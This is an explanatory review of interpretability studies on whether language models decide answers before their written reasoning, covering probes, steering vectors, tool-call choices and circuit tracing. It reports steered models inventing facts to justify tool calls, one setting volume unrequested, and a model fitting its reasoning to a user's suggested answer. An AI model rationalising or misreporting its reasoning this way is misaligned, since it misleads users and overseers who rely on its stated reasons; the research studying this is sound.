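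Comparing a learned steering vector with random vectors can change a study's conclusion. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes an attempt to steer models towards keeping a right answer when a user objects to it. In OLMo-2 7B, the learned vector did no better than a random one of equal length. In Qwen3-8B, the learned vector reduced the share of right answers that the model gave up from 4.8% to 3.2% at best. Random vectors also changed how often Qwen3-8B gave up or corrected its answers.

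### Steering answers to yes/no questions

Cox and colleagues tested five small models, two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5, none trained as reasoning models. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle. For each task, they used 500 questions to compute w and another 500 to test it. They shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so w couldn't simply encode a letter.

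The table shows how well the activations before the reasoning separated the eventual "yes" answers from the "no" answers, as AUROC.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgements | Sports | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
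| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores on logic to the models needing their reasoning more there, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points on the logic puzzles and 9.4 on sports, yet the sports answers were much easier to read early. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic puzzles but also had the highest AUROC on them.

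An answer can also be readable early and still depend on the reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's answers on sports could be read early with an AUROC of 0.956, but when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses, 52% of the answers changed.

For the steering test, they added αw at every generated token, in the layer where w had separated the answers best. They used only questions the model had answered correctly and always pushed towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. In every combination of model and task, w flipped more answers than the random vectors did. The flip rate for random vectors generally levelled off near 50%, as it would for guessing. The gap between w and the random vectors was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random vectors disturbed these larger models less.

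Pushing the internal states strongly also damaged the output. The flip rates leave out responses in which the researchers could find no answer. For most combinations of model and task, they had to stop before full strength because too few readable answers remained.

In one sports question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi, a footballer, shooting a basketball free throw was plausible. Without steering, it wrote a true premise and correctly concluded that the sentence was implausible. With w added at a strength of 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The conclusion follows from a false premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation.

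In the opposite pattern, called non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One puzzle included the statement that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. A steered model repeated this statement and then judged it implausible.

GPT-5-mini sorted the flipped responses into these categories and a third, hallucination, which combines false premises with a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The abstract mentions only confabulation and non-entailment, but hallucination seems to have been the most common. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, GPT-5-mini had labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, and it gave the same label 81.5% of the time when it classified them again. Hallucination became more common as the steering grew stronger, so steering seems to have damaged the models' reasoning as well as redirecting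 it.

Confabulation is better evidence that w carries meaning, because the false premise has to fit the wrong answer. But w probably represents a general concept rather than the answer to a particular question. When Cox and colleagues converted the vectors directly into scores for words, the highest-scoring words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social judgements, though many were unintelligible. Steering towards plausibility in general could change the answer through the written reasoning, by making the model more likely to write that Messi plays basketball and then draw the wrong conclusion from that.

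Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Before the model began reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms and considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models settle the answer mostly in their written reasoning.

The failure could also be due to the steering method. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of the steering tests in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought this design needed a different technique. The failure would be stronger evidence if the researchers who reported it had first shown that steering could change the answer at the point where the model states it. Han and colleagues ran such a check on Qwen3.5-4B,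 using a different kind of steering. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their steering results.

### The decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied a different early choice. A model with access to tools, such as a weather service or a music player, has to decide whether to call one or reply in words. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests need a tool, and others are beyond what the available tools can do.

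Just before the first thinking token, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The predictions became much less accurate about 5% of the way through the thinking, but were close to perfect by the end. The probe's readings before and after the thinking agreed on more than 80% of requests. Unrelated readings would agree on only 51% if each indicated a tool call 57% of the time, the share of When2Call requests that need one.

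The early dip may mean the thinking unsettles the choice. It may also come from the method, because the last token before the thinking always has the same role, while the token 5% of the way through could have almost any role. Probes on single tokens had failed in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, probably for the same reason.

The high scores before the thinking starts may also partly reflect the prompt. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, and for those a probe only has to detect the empty list.

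*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that a more specific signal, indicating that Qwen3-4B is about to call a tool unnecessarily, appears later. Average precision, a score for which 1.0 is perfect, was 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the thinking. The general choice may therefore be readable early even though this kind of mistake mostly develops during the thinking.

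Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model's choice of whether to call a tool by adding a vector to its internal states. The vector was the difference between the average state on requests with a tool call and the average on requests without one. They computed it from the states just before the thinking began, but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it generated its response. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the model's choice, with 100 requests for each direction.

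| Model and requests | Calls prevented, thinking on | Calls prevented, thinking off | Calls induced, thinking on | Calls induced, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | not tested | 79% | not tested |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but only the upper figure matches the detailed results. With thinking on, the rates run from 11% to 79% at the strongest push and from 3% to 79% when weaker pushes are included.

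As a control, the researchers steered the model with a vector from an unrelated true/false task with activations of similar size. This changed none of the choices, which is good evidence that the direction matters. However, they describe adding this vector during generation and don't mention adding it while the model read the prompt, so the control may not match the main test exactly.

In one example, a user writes "play baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B told the user that the tool couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the request was about playing music, not adjusting the volume, but then concluded that the user must want the volume function and set the volume to 100.

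GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to describe 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises the decision the steering imposed, but this describes induced calls better than prevented ones. When steering prevented a call on the same requests, the judges most often agreed that the model had hedged and re-evaluated more (18 of 27 cases). Inducing a call also makes some invention unavoidable, because a model that calls a tool without the information it needs has to make up the missing values.

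Sometimes the model's written reasoning led it to an answer that went against the steering. In one case, a user asked for an application's name and version, which no available tool could provide. The steered model first wrote that it needed a weather function, which wasn't on the list. It then went through the actual tools, found that none was suitable, and correctly declined. Neither the early mistake nor the continued steering determined the outcome.

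*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a vector for calling a tool that works across different tools, subjects and phrasings. The instructions surrounding a request create a default tendency to call a tool, and the content of the request can suppress it. Both influences are already in the prompt, which may explain why a reading taken before the thinking starts is so informative.

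### Rhymes, hints and late refusals

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the internal steps behind individual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, with about 30 million components called features, to imitate the model's computations. Many features become active for a recognisable concept, such as a rabbit or the start of a new sentence. They traced which features promoted which words, then turned those features up or down in the original model to test the explanation.

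The clearest case of an early decision comes from poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", a model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

They also suppressed both words and turned up a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the probable last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, turning up the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

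These experiments show that the model's state at one position, before a line begins, can determine both how the line ends and the words leading up to that ending. But a line of verse is much shorter than a chain of reasoning, and the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

In the second case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said that the answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that makes the product 4. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one.

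On a calculation the model could do, involving the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. So the answer to the cosine question came before the reasoning, but the model took it from the user when it had no way to calculate one. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model relied on the hint, because their method doesn't trace what determines which tokens the model attends to.

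*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tested whether a user's suggestion continues to influence the model after the response has begun. It swapped activations between two versions of a prompt, both at the question and at selected tokens in the response. In its examples, the swap moved the model's predicted words towards those for the other prompt. A suggestion may therefore influence the wording at many points, not only at the start.

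In the third case, the model began to comply with a disguised harmful request, then refused at the start of its second sentence. At first, the features that normally lead to a refusal were barely active, because the model hadn't connected the request for instructions with its subject. When the researchers turned up a feature for that connection just after the first word, the model could refuse immediately.

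By the middle of the first sentence, the features for the harmful subject were active, but the model usually kept going. At one point, it backed out in about 30% of its possible continuations. After the next word, it continued to the end of the sentence or clause in nearly all of them. This lock-in through text lasted only until the model could change direction grammatically.

The researchers also turned off the features for starting a new sentence. When they held the model's attention fixed, it mostly refused directly, without first writing "However", but it kept complying when they let its attention change too. So the start of a new sentence mattered for the refusal, but much of its effect passed through attention, which the method doesn't explain.

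These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that these mechanisms exist in one model from 2024, but not how often they operate.

### What continued steering leaves open

The yes/no and tool-calling experiments show that certain directions in the activations affect the outcome, but they don't show that the state before the reasoning settled the outcome, because in both studies the steering continued throughout the response. Cox and colleagues computed w at the last token before the reasoning but started adding it only after that token, so the state their probe had read was unchanged.

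Suppose a model has a 12% chance of answering "yes", which corresponds to log-odds of −2. If steering adds 0.1 to the log-odds at each of 40 tokens and the effects add up, the log-odds rise to 2, an 88% chance of "yes". The same push at the first token alone would raise the chance only to 13%. Continued steering can therefore flip the answer even when the starting state has almost no influence.

Cox and colleagues argue that in non-entailment cases, such as the one about limes, the answer does not depend on the written reasoning, since the premises stay true while the answer changes. But they were still adding w when the model wrote its answer, so the steering may simply have made "no" more likely as the next word. They acknowledge this and leave it to future work to stop the steering before the answer.

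Steering also seems to work partly through the text the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest steering changed more tool choices with thinking on than off. Thinking gives the model more tokens at which steering can act, and more text that can support the new choice. Yang and colleagues found that steering reversed far fewer refusals when they held the original thinking fixed than when the model rewrote it.

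### One change before the reasoning starts

A more direct test would change the activations only once, at the last token before the reasoning, and then let the model write its response. Later tokens could still attend to the changed state, as they would to a real early decision. Because sampled responses vary, researchers would need many responses to each question, with and without the change.

Researchers could then find out how the change affects the answer by pairing each starting state with each piece of reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hinted and plain prompts. Let s₀ be the original state and s₁ the changed one, and let c₀ and c₁ be the reasoning that the model writes after each, cut off before it states an answer. F(s, c) is the probability, given state s and reasoning c, of the answer that the change favours.

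Suppose F(s₀, c₀) is 0.05 and F(s₁, c₁) is 0.70, so the early state affects the answer. If F(s₁, c₀) is 0.10 and F(s₀, c₁) is 0.60, the state affects the answer mainly by changing the reasoning the model writes. If those two values are swapped, the answer depends mainly on the early state, and the model would reach it with either piece of reasoning.

In the arithmetic experiments by Kudo and colleagues, which came close to this design, the early value affected the answer only through the written steps. In the rhymes, however, changing the activations at the line break affected the last word even with the rest of the line in place.

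The strength of a single change is hard to choose. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out how strong a push at one token must be to imitate a weaker push at many. If λ is the strength at each of many tokens, aᵢ is the attention that a later token pays to token i, and j is the one token to be steered, the matching strength is

β = λ × Σᵢ aᵢ / aⱼ

This holds approximately for a single attention component with everything else fixed. If 128 tokens receive equal attention and λ is 0.1, β is 12.8. A single push at the old strength might therefore fail just because it is too weak. But a very strong push could put the model in a state that no real question produces.

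Copying a whole state from another run avoids this problem, because the model actually produced that state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied states from a model's written reasoning into the last position of a prompt that asked only for the answer. The rest of the prompt stayed the same and the model used greedy decoding, so any change in the answer had to come from the copied state. To test whether an early decision causes the answer, researchers could copy a state from a question the model answers "yes" into a question it answers "no", then let the model reason before answering.

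However, a copied state contains much more than an answer, including the facts of the other question. A suitable control is to copy a state from a different question that has the same answer as the original. As another control, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaced the copied states with vectors of the same length that pointed partly or wholly in a random direction.

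Han and colleagues swapped whole states at a single position in the middle of the reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B's responses to a logic puzzle, they replaced the state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap. Since a swap can change the next name with almost no visible effect on the conclusion, a test of early decisions has to follow the response to its end.

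Changing a model's internal state at a single token can also affect whether it reconsiders. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) added a confidence vector only at the last token of a sentence proposing an answer. This changed the model's tendency to backtrack more reliably than rewriting the text to sound more or less confident, although adding a confidently worded sentence worked better in one of the two settings.

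Zhu and Zhu have the most direct evidence that steering a model once, before it responds, can have a lasting effect. They steered four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families only at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect that steering every token had on refusals and on the tone of a reply. It also affected whether a model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, even though the reasoning came in between. But a model can settle on the format of its answer without having solved the problem.

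Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell whether a lasting internal state or the words the model wrote carried the effect forward. In one of their examples, the steered model began with "Sorry" and then refused. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar change on word problems. Steering changed the most likely first token from a number or symbol that begins an answer to "Let", which often begins a worked solution.

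Changing the activations early on might therefore directly affect only the first word, with the rest of the answer following from the text already written. Researchers could check this by keeping the changed activations but supplying the first word the model would have written without the change.
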